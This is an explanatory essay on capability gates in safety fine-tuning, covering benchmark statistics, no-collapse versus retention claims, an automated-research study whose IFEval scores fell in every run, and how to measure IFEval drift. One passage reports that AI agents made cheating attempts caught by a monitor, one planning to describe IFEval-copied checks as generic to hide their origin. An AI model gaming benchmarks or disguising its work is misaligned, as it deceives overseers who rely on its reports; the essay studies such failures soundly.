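# Capability gates in safety fine-tuning: ruling out collapse and showing that capability is unchanged

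## What a capability gate is and which two claims it can support

A capability gate is a rule, fixed in advance, for rejecting a trained model if its score on a capability benchmark falls too far below the starting model's. The starting model is the language model before an intervention, usually training meant to make it safer. A capability benchmark is a set of test questions on some general skill, such as mathematics or following instructions. Developers use gates because a safety method can do well on every safety test and still make the model useless, for example by making it refuse all requests, harmful or not.

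When a model passes a capability gate, its developer can make one of two claims, depending on the gate's design. The no-collapse claim is that the developer found no decline large enough for the gate to reject the model. The retention claim is stronger, because it says that any decline is smaller than a margin declared in advance. The margin is the largest decline, in percentage points, that counts as no loss. A pass usually supports only the no-collapse claim, but readers easily mistake it for the retention claim.

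### Safety fine-tuning and the alignment tax

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Safety fine-tuning trains an existing model further, for a comparatively short time, to change one kind of behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests, flattering the user, or inventing facts. The developer supplies examples of the wanted behaviour, or pairs of better and worse answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the wanted answers more probable.

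A model has no separate set of weights for each skill. It uses the same weights that change to make a refusal more likely when it does long division or keeps a summary under fifty words, and the training objective contains no term for long division unless somebody adds one. Fine-tuning can therefore make the model worse at other skills. This problem is called catastrophic forgetting, and *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck et al., 2026) cites work on it from as early as 1989.

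The loss of capability caused by safety training is usually called the alignment tax or safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues with the first study of it, in 2021. Lin and colleagues later studied it more broadly. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), they found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, reduced models' ability in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The same survey describes an experiment in which Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a reasoning model on two safety datasets and found that greater safety came with a greater loss of general capability.

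Three benchmarks are commonly used to check for such losses. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) uses all three in its gate. MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects. GSM8K tests mathematics with multi-step problems that have numerical answers. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format.

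The same kind of safety training can sharply lower a model's score on one of these benchmarks while barely changing or even raising its score on another. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) gives scores before and after multilingual safety training for several versions of a model called Apertus. A round of supervised safety training lowered the instruction-tuned version's GSM8K score from 63.3 to 50.3, but its MMLU score only from 61.6 to 60.1. In an earlier version from the same vendor, the same kind of training raised IFEval from 61.0 to 70.2 and lowered GSM8K from 56.8 to 49.2.

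Sources disagree about whether safety training has to reduce capability, partly over definitions. The 2025 survey defines the safety tax as something that safety training will "inevitably" cause, which makes the loss true by definition instead of something to test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats the evidence as a reason to measure safety and usefulness together, without assuming that a loss is unavoidable. That reading seems better because there are counterexamples. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that reasoning was not compromised by a form of safety training that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

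*SAVeR²* (2026) gives a more workable definition, in which the tax is the drop in reasoning performance from the base model, or zero if there is no drop. This works for true performance, but not when applied directly to benchmark scores, because scores vary by chance. Even if a safety method changed nothing, the trained model would score lower than the base model on nearly half of all fresh tests, and each of those drops could be reported as a tax.

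### A score is an estimate

Suppose a model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly, a score of 70%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions. The score matters as an estimate of the share the model would get right in that population. On another draw of 200 questions, the same model could easily have answered 134 or 147 correctly.

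The standard error measures how far such estimates typically stray. For questions marked right or wrong, with p the score as a proportion and n the number of questions, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.70 and n = 200, this gives a standard error of √(0.21/200) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, here from 63.6% to 76.4%. As Krishnamachari (2026) explains in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, the 95% means that if one repeated the experiment many times, roughly 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true value. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many questions. With 800 questions, the interval would still extend about 3.2 points to either side.

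The formula depends on a choice of population and on the bell-curve approximation behind the factor 1.96. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The simple interval is valid for the wider universe and too wide for the fixed set. Anyone who runs a gate to protect a skill, rather than performance on a particular list of questions, wants the wider universe. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper, advises against the bell-curve approximation below a few hundred items, and one of its examples is a tool-use benchmark with only 20 questions. For a score of 140 out of 200, the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 63.3% to 75.9%, which is close to the simple interval. The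 difference would be larger with fewer questions or a score close to 0% or 100%.

Reports of safety training often leave the reader to work out this uncertainty. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) tested a safety method on four models and describes the changes on most benchmarks as slight; on MMLU they range from a gain of 0.69 points to a loss of 3.15. Whether noise could explain the 3.15-point loss depends on how many questions the models answered. For a score near 60%, the standard error is about 0.4 points on the full MMLU test of 14,042 questions and about 2.8 points on a sample of 300. The loss would be hard to dismiss on the full test but could easily be noise on the sample. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that even on a few thousand items, a 2-point gap between two models is often within the noise.

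Adding more questions also cannot determine whether a decline is "slight", because that depends on how large a decline the developer has decided to tolerate. The retention claim requires the developer to name that amount beforehand.

### Two claims with opposite burdens of proof

Let D be the true decline, which is the starting model's accuracy minus the trained model's over the whole population of questions, and let M be the margin. Each claim corresponds to a hypothesis test, in which the analyst starts with an assumption (the null hypothesis) and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong enough.

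- No-collapse claim. Starting assumption: D ≤ 0, the model has lost nothing. The model passes unless the data contradict this.
- Retention claim. Starting assumption: D ≥ M, the model has lost at least the margin. The model passes only if the data contradict this.

In a test for retention, the burden of proof falls on whoever claims the model is unharmed, whereas in a test for collapse it falls on whoever suspects damage. Statisticians call a retention test a non-inferiority test, or an equivalence test when the margin applies in both directions. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) gives a practical introduction.

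Environmental regulators have had to choose between the same two starting points. The European *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* has analysts of field studies start by assuming that a pesticide does harm, because earlier stages of the assessment have not excluded it. It criticizes the usual procedure because people often interpret a failure to find an effect as a complete lack of effects. *The use of statistical tools in field testing of putative effects*, which discusses field trials with genetically modified crops, argues that an equivalence test makes whoever wants to demonstrate safety responsible for a large, well-replicated experiment. Under the ordinary test, that party has little reason to pay for one.

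A gate can wrongly reject a model that has lost no capability, or wrongly pass one whose capability has fallen by the margin or more. The test's designer sets the rate of one error directly, conventionally at 5%, and the rate of the other then depends on the number of questions.

| | Gate for the no-collapse claim | Gate for the retention claim |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of rejecting a model that has lost nothing | Fixed by the designer, e.g. 5% | High in a small test |
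| Rate of passing a model that has lost the margin or more | High in a small test | At most the designer's figure, e.g. 5% |
| Effect of a small test | Bad models get through | Good models fail |
| Who bears the cost | People who rely on the model | The developer |

Suppose a starting model has a true accuracy of 70%, and we test it and the trained model on 200 questions each, treating the two runs as separate samples. The standard error of the difference between their scores is about 4.6 points. If the trained model has truly lost 5 points, a no-collapse gate with a 5% error rate will reject it only about three times in ten. If it has lost nothing, a retention gate with a 5-point margin and the same error rate will pass it only about three times in ten. With 2,000 questions each, both figures rise to about 96%. Comparing the models question by question can give better results with the same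 number of questions. The two 200-question tests are equally weak statistically, but when the data are inconclusive, the no-collapse gate passes the model and the retention gate stops it.

This gives developers an incentive to use fewer questions in a no-collapse gate, since doing so saves money and also makes a damaged model more likely to pass. The incentive matters even if developers act in good faith.

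### Absence of evidence

Reading a no-collapse result as a retention result is an old mistake, best documented in medicine. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995), the classic statement of the problem, discusses clinical trials that found no significant difference between treatments. Doctors called such trials "negative", as if they had shown the treatments to be equally good, when usually the data were inconclusive.

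Altman and Bland's main example is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from enlarged veins. A calculation had suggested that the researchers needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled only 100. With so few, the trial had a 5% chance of producing a significant result even if there was a real difference large enough to matter to patients. The researchers found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their own 95% interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. Trials this inadequate were not unusual. Altman and Bland cite a review of 71 trials that found no significant difference, and only 30% of them were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference in effectiveness.

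They also describe the harm this mistake can do. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack reached significance on their own, but together the trials showed a 22% reduction in mortality. The many inconclusive results delayed recognition that the treatment worked.

A significance test yields a p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the starting assumption, called the null hypothesis, were true. A p-value can provide evidence against the null hypothesis but never for it, as Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence*. A high p-value may mean that there is no meaningful difference, or that the sample was too small or too noisy to reveal one. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, still count confusing these two possibilities among the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific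 literature.

A no-collapse capability gate produces "negative" results in this sense. Suppose the earlier model, which got 140 answers out of 200 right, gets 134 right after safety training. The observed decline is 3 points, which no ordinary test would find significant. But the 95% interval for the difference, again treating the runs as separate samples, stretches from a gain of about 6 points to a loss of about 12. It is true that the model "passed", but saying that its capability is unchanged ignores most of that interval. Altman and Bland's remedy was to ask for the size of an association, with its interval, whenever someone says there is no evidence of one. The same remedy works for benchmarks.

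### The case for collapse gates

A collapse gate is still useful, because a pass rules out a decline so large that the gate would almost certainly have caught it. In the 200-question example, a true loss of 20 points would go undetected about once in 200 tries. It is reasonable to check for damage of that size first, since training can fail outright or teach a model to refuse harmless questions along with harmful ones, and a small test is enough to detect either problem.

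The alternative also requires a lot of testing. Under the same assumptions as before, a developer would need about 6,500 questions per benchmark for each model to have an 80% chance of passing an unchanged model at a margin of 2 points. That may be reasonable for a model about to be released, but it is excessive for a candidate that will probably lose to a better one within the hour. Chen and colleagues had AI agents propose 1,601 training methods, each with about half an hour of training, and chose samples of 200 to 300 questions per benchmark so that the full set of benchmarks would run in minutes on one GPU.

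The two errors also have different consequences in a search. If a screening gate wrongly passes a damaged candidate, the developer can still catch it in a larger test before release. A wrongly rejected candidate is normally lost, and an undersized retention gate would reject most of the good ones. Screening with a collapse gate is therefore defensible, as long as the developer either runs the larger test on the surviving candidate or claims no more than the screening showed. Chen and colleagues write in their appendix that their gate "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged".

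## What one published gate let through: IFEval in ten safety fine-tuning runs

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes a capability gate in enough detail to show what it let through. The paper is a version of the August 2026 Anthropic study introduced above, with a slightly different title. In all ten of its main runs, the reported model passed the gate even though its IFEval score had fallen.

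### The experiment

Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether AI agents could do a fairly routine kind of safety research by themselves. They picked ten alignment failures, meaning unwanted behaviours that already have public benchmarks. They matched each failure with one of five open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, choosing a model that had plenty of room to improve.

Five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each round an agent searched the literature, proposed a method and wrote a program to train the model. A separate evaluator then scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result where the other four could read it.

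For each of three to five safety benchmarks, the evaluator computed what share of the gap between the starting model's score and a perfect score the training had closed. The safety score is the geometric mean of these shares. Because a geometric mean multiplies its inputs, a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall.

The ranking counted capability only as a pass or a fail. A fail disqualified a method whatever its safety score, but a pass did not show how much capability the model had lost. Two methods that passed with equal safety results therefore ranked the same, even if one lowered the IFEval score by 10 points and the other did not lower it at all.

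### The gate

The gate used 700 test questions. Chen and colleagues drew them once, at random, from the public test sets and reused them for every model and method, so a change in score could not come from a change of questions.

- **MMLU, 300 questions.** The evaluator shows the model a question with four lettered options and checks which letter has the highest probability of coming next. The model never writes an answer, so its writing could get much worse without affecting this score.
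- **GSM8K, 200 problems.** The model works through the problem in writing, and the evaluator compares the last number with the correct answer. Chen and colleagues kept the written working because models this small do so badly without it that the gate could not have detected a real loss.
- **IFEval, 200 prompts.** These carry 302 instructions between them, and a prompt counts as correct only if the response satisfies every instruction in it. This is called prompt-level strict scoring.

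The study's checking program handles 20 of IFEval's 25 families of instruction, and the researchers skipped any prompt that used one of the other five, such as a requirement to answer in a particular language. The scores are fine for comparing a model before and after training, but they aren't comparable with published IFEval scores for the same models.

Under this rule, a method fails if, on any of the three benchmarks, the trained model's 95% confidence interval lies wholly below the starting model's. If the starting model gets 140 of 200 prompts right, as in the earlier example, the trained model passes that benchmark as long as the top of its interval reaches 63.6%, the bottom of the starting model's interval.

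Chen and colleagues write that they chose samples large enough for the gate to catch a real capability regression. They also estimate that the gate rejected a method only if its score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 points, because both intervals are wide and must not overlap. Together, these statements imply that a regression is "real" only if the number of correct answers falls by more than a tenth of all the questions.

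### What passed

| Alignment failure | Behaviour to reduce | Starting model | Safety gap closed | Fall in IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Asserting falsehoods under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | 9.5 to 12.0 points |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | 9.5 to 12.0 points |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with disguised harmful requests | Phi-4-mini | 67% | 9.5 to 12.0 points |
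| Privacy violation | Revealing or misusing personal information | Phi-4-mini | 57% | 9.5 to 12.0 points |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | 9.5 to 12.0 points |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for the user's goal | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | Shown only in a chart |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape the text | Olmo-3-7B | 60% | Shown only in a chart |
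| Power seeking | Taking harmful actions for an advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | Shown only in a chart |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Olmo-3-7B | 39% | Shown only in a chart |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | Shown only in a chart |

Chen and colleagues report that IFEval scores fell in all ten runs. For five of the runs, they give a single range of 9.5 to 12.0 points, which on a test of 200 prompts means that the trained model fully satisfied 19 to 24 fewer prompts than before. They show the size of the other five drops only in a bar chart.

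The other two benchmarks held up better. MMLU was flat or higher in eight of the ten runs. GSM8K was flat or higher in seven and fell in two, by 10.0 points for reward hacking and 5.0 for social bias. The text does not give a GSM8K result for the remaining run.

The five large IFEval falls are spread across four of the five models, so one fragile model can't explain them. The choice of model alone doesn't explain them either, because Qwen3.5-2B was used in three runs and only one of those had a large fall. The runs also show no simple trade-off between safety and instruction following. The reward-hacking run closed more of its safety gap than any other run, and the loss the authors single out there is in arithmetic.

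Of all the methods the agents proposed, 63% included a protection against this kind of loss, which the authors call a capability-retain anchor. It is either a penalty for moving away from the starting model's outputs or ordinary instruction data mixed into the training set.

The best deception method went further, according to the full description printed in the study. It trains Gemma-2-2B to give the same honest answer whether or not the prompt adds pressure to say something false. The agent that wrote the method foresaw that a model trained to disregard manipulative text added to a question may also start to disregard harmless added text, such as a request for a particular format. The training data therefore included prompts with format instructions, paired with answers that a program had checked for compliance, and the method gave these examples extra weight. The description cites the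 IFEval paper as the basis for the format constraints. The IFEval score still fell by at least 9.5 points in the deception run, though it might have fallen further without these examples.

At least one agent seems to have seen IFEval as an obstacle. The researchers' monitor flagged 39 cheating attempts, and in ten of them the agent had built training data that copied a benchmark's format. One agent planned to describe its new format checks as generic so they would not look copied from IFEval's categories. None of these ten reached the top three on its leaderboard.

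### How the authors describe the result

The descriptions of this result get weaker as the text gets closer to the data. Anthropic makes the strongest claim in its short announcement, that Claude found fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities". The announcement also lists avoiding such damage as one of the study's three aims and reports that the methods succeeded on each. The PDF's abstract uses the phrase "preserving general capability". The summary at the top of the web version says "largely preserving", but its conclusion omits "largely". Only the appendix reports, in the same words in both versions, that IFEval fell in every run and that passing the gate does not certify unchanged capability.

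"Largely preserving" fairly describes the MMLU results and most of the GSM8K results. It does not fit IFEval, which fell in all ten runs and by about 10 points or more in five of them. "Without degrading capabilities" claims that capability was retained, and passing a gate that allows a 12-point drop cannot support that claim.

The paper's limitations section and the announcement both warn that the researchers measured only mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction following, so the methods may have harmed other capabilities. This caveat doesn't cover the problem with instruction following, which was measured. A reader who relied on the caveat would conclude that all three measured capabilities were fine.

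The abstract would have been more accurate, and not much longer, if it had said that no capability score collapsed but that instruction following declined in all ten runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

### The defence of the gate

A quick collapse gate is easiest to defend when a search consists of many short training runs, as Chen and colleagues' search did.

Collapse is also a realistic danger in this kind of work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier automated system for safety fine-tuning, also from Anthropic's fellows programme. Training settings that had worked on Qwen-2.5-7B cut Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 46% to 12%. A gate like the one in the later study would have caught that easily. Some of the 30 training ideas that human researchers contributed to the later study for comparison failed its gate and scored zero.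 In one of that study's larger runs, on a 72-billion-parameter model, 24 of the 90 rejected submissions had failed on GSM8K.

The authors also disclosed the weakness. In their appendix, they name the benchmark that suffered, give the size of the larger falls, estimate how big a drop the gate would tolerate, and explain what a pass means. Critics of the gate rely on this information. Many papers report an average over several capability benchmarks and call it "comparable", which would have hidden the pattern.

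The need for speed explains why the study used the gate to search through hundreds of methods, but it is a much weaker reason to rely on the gate for the ten models reported at the end. Chen and colleagues gave those ten models considerable extra safety testing, using benchmarks that the agents had never seen and simulated conversations of up to five turns with an auditing tool called Petri, but the capability results for the same models come from the gate's 700 questions. The complete IFEval has 541 prompts, and running it on the ten trained models and five starting models would have taken fifteen evaluations. Those evaluations would not have settled whether a loss of 2 points was real, but they would have given much better estimates of losses around 10 points.

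### Other safety-training studies

Other studies suggest that IFEval scores often fall after safety training, but not always, and that the drop can be much smaller than in the Anthropic runs.

The closest comparison is *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which also automates the search for training methods. The system attacks a model with several jailbreaking techniques, trains it on the attacks that succeeded, and repeats the process with the improved model. Across four models, the average success rate of a multi-turn attack not used in training fell from 86.01% to 31.45%. Each model's IFEval score also fell, but only by 1.31 to 2.07 points, in a single run per model.

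These figures use more lenient scoring. Zheng and colleagues count each instruction separately, and their "loose" scoring allows small departures in format, such as an introductory line before the answer. The Anthropic study scores whole prompts and allows no such departures. This makes the two sets of numbers hard to compare directly but probably does not explain most of the difference. IFEval prompts contain about one and a half instructions on average, so a 2-point loss counted by instruction would usually be a loss of about 3 points counted by prompt. Each of the four drops is also small enough that it could be noise on its own.

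The *ReSI* gate differs from the Anthropic one in a way that may matter. It accepts a newly trained model only if safety has improved, instruction following has held up and refusals of harmless requests have stayed within a limit. The thresholds are set relative to the first model in every round. Otherwise, small losses could add up over several rounds without any single round failing. If no candidate passes, the system keeps its current model and stops. The training recipes can also mix ordinary tasks with the safety examples, in proportions that the search adjusts. The two studies used different models, attacks and training budgets, so we cannot tell how much of the better result comes from the gate.

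In some cases, IFEval scores did not appear to fall. The Apertus model mentioned earlier scored higher after safety training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) moves the safety training into pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. It reports strict and loose IFEval scores and calls them comparable to a baseline model's. Without a stated margin, "comparable" does not amount to a claim that capability was retained. The comparison is also between two separately pretrained models, so it cannot show what safety training does to a model that already follows instructions well.

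Studies of this kind now regularly include IFEval, even some that don't use it to decide whether a model is acceptable. *LocalAlign* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, uses it as one of five tests of general usefulness and compares the defended model with the undefended one. The defence could damage instruction following because it has to teach a model to ignore some instructions and obey others. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other and includes IFEval in its check on general capability. The defender's reward depends only on whether its answers are safe and whether it refuses the right requests. It doesn't directly protect instruction following, which therefore has to be tested after training. Yu and colleagues conclude that their method does not degrade general capabilities.

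Zhang and colleagues aimed to lose no more than 1% on each capability benchmark, a rule that looks far stricter than Anthropic's August gate. They did not report IFEval. After training against sycophancy, their Qwen model met the target on MMLU-Pro, where it went from 52.9% to 52.4%, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where it went from 31.5% to 33.5%.

However, a strict tolerance does not help much if the measurement is imprecise. Zhang and colleagues report uncertainties of 2.3 to 2.5 points for these scores, which would match one standard error on a test of about 400 questions. If they are standard errors, and we treat the two runs as separate samples, a model that had lost nothing would still appear to lose more than 1 point on a given benchmark nearly two times in five. The observed loss of half a point on MMLU-Pro would be compatible with anything from a gain of about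 6 points to a loss of about 7.

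## Measuring a change in IFEval

Benchmark drift is the change in a model's benchmark score from before an intervention to after it, with the measurement held fixed. Most of the work in measuring it is making sure that only the model differs between the two scores. An evaluator has to choose one of IFEval's four scores, fix every setting that could affect it, and rerun the unchanged starting model to see how much its score varies between runs. Only then can the evaluator work out how many prompts, responses and training runs a claim needs.

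### How IFEval works

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which uses only instructions that a short program can check. Human judges are slow and expensive, and they disagree about questions such as whether a text has "a funny tone". Language models also make mistakes as judges. IFEval has 25 types of instruction in nine groups: keywords, length, the language of the response, required content such as a postscript, formats such as bullet points or JSON, upper and lower case, opening and closing text, punctuation, and combinations such as repeating the request before answering it.

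The benchmark has 541 prompts, each an ordinary request, such as writing an email, with one to three of these instructions. To make the prompts, Zhou and colleagues attached randomly chosen instructions to basic requests, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, and then checked and edited every prompt by hand. Without the rephrasing, a model could score well by recognising one fixed wording.

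The program checks only the form of a response. One of the paper's examples asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words. The program only counts the words, so a response with the wrong name would pass. A refusal would also pass because refusals are short. IFEval therefore measures a narrow skill, but it is cheap to run and anyone can repeat the measurement.

IFEval gives each instruction a strict and a loose result. Strict scoring checks the response as the model wrote it. Loose scoring also checks seven edited versions, which remove the bold and italic asterisks, the first line, the last line, or some combination of these. If any of the eight versions passes, the instruction counts as followed. This prevents a harmless opening such as "Sure, here it is:" from causing a failure, but it also passes some responses that did not follow the instruction. For example,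 an overlong response may meet its word limit once a line is removed. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

Either kind of result can be counted by instruction (the share of all instructions followed) or by prompt (the share of prompts in which the model followed every instruction), which gives four scores.

Suppose a prompt asks for a note declining an invitation and gives three instructions: use at most 40 words, use no commas, and finish with the exact phrase "See you on Monday." The model writes a 25-word note that meets all three, but above the note it adds the line "Sure, here is the note:", which contains a comma.

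| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-level | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Prompt-level | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

If the starting model wrote the same note without the opening line, it scored 100% on all four counts. The comma costs the trained model 100 points on the prompt-level strict score, 33 points on the instruction-level strict score, and nothing on the loose scores. (A fall confined to the strict scores can also be a clue to its cause.)

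If a model follows each instruction with probability q, independently of the others, it satisfies a three-instruction prompt with probability q³. When q drops from 0.90 to 0.85, the instruction-level score falls by 5 points, while the prompt-level score on three-instruction prompts falls from 72.9% to 61.4%. The difference is smaller over a whole benchmark because many prompts contain only one instruction. The prompt-level score can also change less than the instruction-level score if the new failures occur in prompts that the model was already failing. In the original IFEval results, GPT-4's lead over PaLM 2 S, a much smaller model, was largest on the prompt-level strict score, at 33.8 points, compared with 26.3 on the instruction-level loose score.

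Papers differ in which of the four scores they call "the IFEval score". *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four and describes this as the standard protocol. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports the two strict scores, but labels the prompt-level one with the subscript "ins", which a reader could easily take to mean instruction-level. GPT-4's result from 2023 is 76.9, 81.3 or 83.6, depending on the convention. Mixing two of these conventions could produce a false decline of about 2 to 7 points between two identical models.

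Besides being sensitive, the prompt-level strict score is useful for a gate because it gives each prompt a single right-or-wrong result, which makes it easy to compare two models prompt by prompt. Counting by instruction gives more results, 302 instead of 200 in the Anthropic study's sample, but instructions in the same prompt share one response and tend to fail together. Treating the 302 results as independent underestimates the uncertainty.

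### What to hold fixed

Several settings can change an IFEval score without any change in the model's weights.

| Setting | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Prompts | One sample of prompts may be harder than another |
| Chat template (the markers that separate the user's message from the model's answer) | Models often answer badly under an unfamiliar template |
| System prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) | "Be concise" alters length and format |
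| Temperature (how randomly the model picks each word) | A higher value makes responses vary more |
| Token limit (the maximum length of a response) | A response cut short loses its closing phrase |
| Reasoning text | Working left in the response adds words, commas and capitals |
| Scorer version | A corrected checker may pass what the old one failed |
| Inference software and hardware | Different rounding occasionally changes a word |

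The template and the default temperature are easy to change by accident, because they are often stored in small files beside the weights and a training script may save new ones. Comparing the complete text that reaches each model, including the template and system prompt, is a good safeguard. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, did this for public test results from original and compressed models, using hashes, which are short codes computed from a text that in practice differ whenever the text does. Singh counted an item only if its hash was the same in both runs, and dropped any comparison in which fewer than 99% of the shared items matched. In some published comparisons, the two runs had no items in common, which was impossible to tell from the overall scores.

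If safety training makes a model reason at greater length before it answers, the same token limit will cut off more of its answers. The resulting drop in IFEval score is real for anyone who uses the model with that limit, but a higher limit might remove it. Reporting how many of each model's responses hit the limit lets readers see whether this happened.

Scoring can matter more than any of this. To mark a GSM8K response, a program uses an extraction filter to find the final answer in the model's written working. Singh changed only this filter, applied it to the same outputs from the same model, and the GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Singh found this problem without looking for it. It was one of two configuration faults that turned up within eight days on a version of the testing software that the project had deliberately frozen, so freezing the version is not enough to prevent such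 faults.

Singh then tried five configuration changes on one unchanged 1.5-billion-parameter model. Each changed between 0.84 and 1.59 times as many item results as quantization did (storing a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory). This exploratory test used 400 MMLU questions and 200 GSM8K problems, and did not include IFEval. IFEval's checkers don't need a filter to find a final answer, but evaluators still have to decide what counts as the response, for example whether to remove the reasoning first.

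Comparing a starting model's score from its vendor's documentation with an in-house score for the trained model is therefore risky. Chen and colleagues avoided this by measuring each of their five starting models themselves. Saving every response also helps, because rescoring saved responses takes little time and any change in the score must come from the scorer.

### Rerunning the starting model

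The first check, before any training, should be to run the starting model twice under the planned settings and compare the results prompt by prompt. Churn is the share of prompts whose result changes, in either direction, and in this check none of it is due to training.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, did this with Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on six benchmarks, including IFEval, with 25,282 items in total. Their reference run used vLLM on eight H100 GPUs. They then repeated the run under four conditions that in theory should have changed nothing.

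| Difference from the reference run | Churn | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (same command again) | 1.31% | +0.02 points |
| One processor instead of eight | 2.40% | +0.01 points |
| Older A100 processors | 2.73% | +0.14 points |
| A different inference program | 2.76% | +0.08 points |

The cause is rounding. The model calculates with 16-bit numbers, and at that precision (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software, and even which other requests the machine is processing at the same time. This can change the output even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable next word. When two words are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can swap them, and the rest of the response then continues from a different word. On IFEval, the new wording may include a forbidden comma or exceed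 a word limit.

Overall accuracy hardly changed in these reruns because gains and losses cancelled out over 25,282 items. They cancel less completely in a small test. If churn is 2.76% on 200 prompts, five or six results change. If each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the standard deviation of the net change is √(0.0276/200), or about 1.2 points. A 2-point difference between two runs of the same model would not be unusual.

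Churn on IFEval alone could well be higher. Its 541 prompts make up only about 2% of the suite, and a long free-form response has more places to diverge than a multiple-choice answer. Kübler and colleagues cite work by Yuan and colleagues in which the accuracy of reasoning models, which write much longer responses, differed by up to 9% between runs that should have been equivalent. Measuring the rate on one's own model and prompts is better than using a figure from elsewhere.

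If the rerun shows churn of a few percent and a net change close to zero, the setup is probably stable. Much higher churn when the temperature was meant to be zero suggests that something was not held fixed, perhaps the temperature. If the starting and trained models will run on different machines, the rerun should use both machines.

A score can be wrong even when a rerun reproduces it, because a badly chosen extraction filter causes the same error both times. I would trust only a reading of a couple of dozen failed responses from each model to catch that kind of fault.

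An error in the starting model's score also affects every comparison that uses it. The ten IFEval falls in the Anthropic study were calculated from five starting scores, and three of the runs share the score for Qwen3.5-2B. If that score were 2 points too high, all three falls would look 2 points too large. An error of that size could not explain a fall of 9.5 points or more, but it could explain most or all of a fall of 2 or 3 points. Measuring the starting model several times and averaging the scores adds little work, since one starting model is usually compared with many candidates.

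### Four sources of variation

Rounding is one of four reasons why a measured drift can differ from the true effect of training. Each has its own remedy.

| Source | What reduces it |
|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | More prompts, and the same prompts for both models |
| Sampling of responses | Temperature zero, or an average over several responses per prompt |
| Numerical differences | The same software, hardware and batch settings, and repeated runs |
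| Training seed | Several training runs with different seeds |

The usual standard error for a benchmark score reflects uncertainty from the choice of prompts, and running the full IFEval instead of a 200-prompt sample reduces it. Giving both models the same prompts removes some of this uncertainty from the difference between their scores, and a paired test accounts for that by comparing the models prompt by prompt.

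Sampling responses can change far more results between runs than rounding does. In a separate experiment, Kübler and colleagues ran the same Llama model ten times on MMLU-Pro at a temperature of 0.3, which they chose because it changed about 20% of the results each time. The result never changed on 5,604 of the 12,032 questions. If 20% of the results change on a set of 200 prompts, the standard deviation of the net change between two runs is about 3.2 points, and averaging four responses per prompt would halve it.

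Temperature zero avoids this noise altogether, but it tests only one response to each prompt, which users may never see if the deployed model runs at a higher temperature. It is a sensible choice for a quick gate, but a claim about what users will experience is better tested at the deployment temperature, with several responses sampled per prompt.

No amount of testing reduces the variation between training runs. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, which decides such things as the order of the training examples. The same recipe with two seeds produces two different models, and one may have lost more capability than the other. Let S be the standard deviation of the true drift between seeds, T the number of training runs, and E the standard error from everything on the testing side. The standard error of the average drift is then roughly

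SE = √(S²/T + E²)

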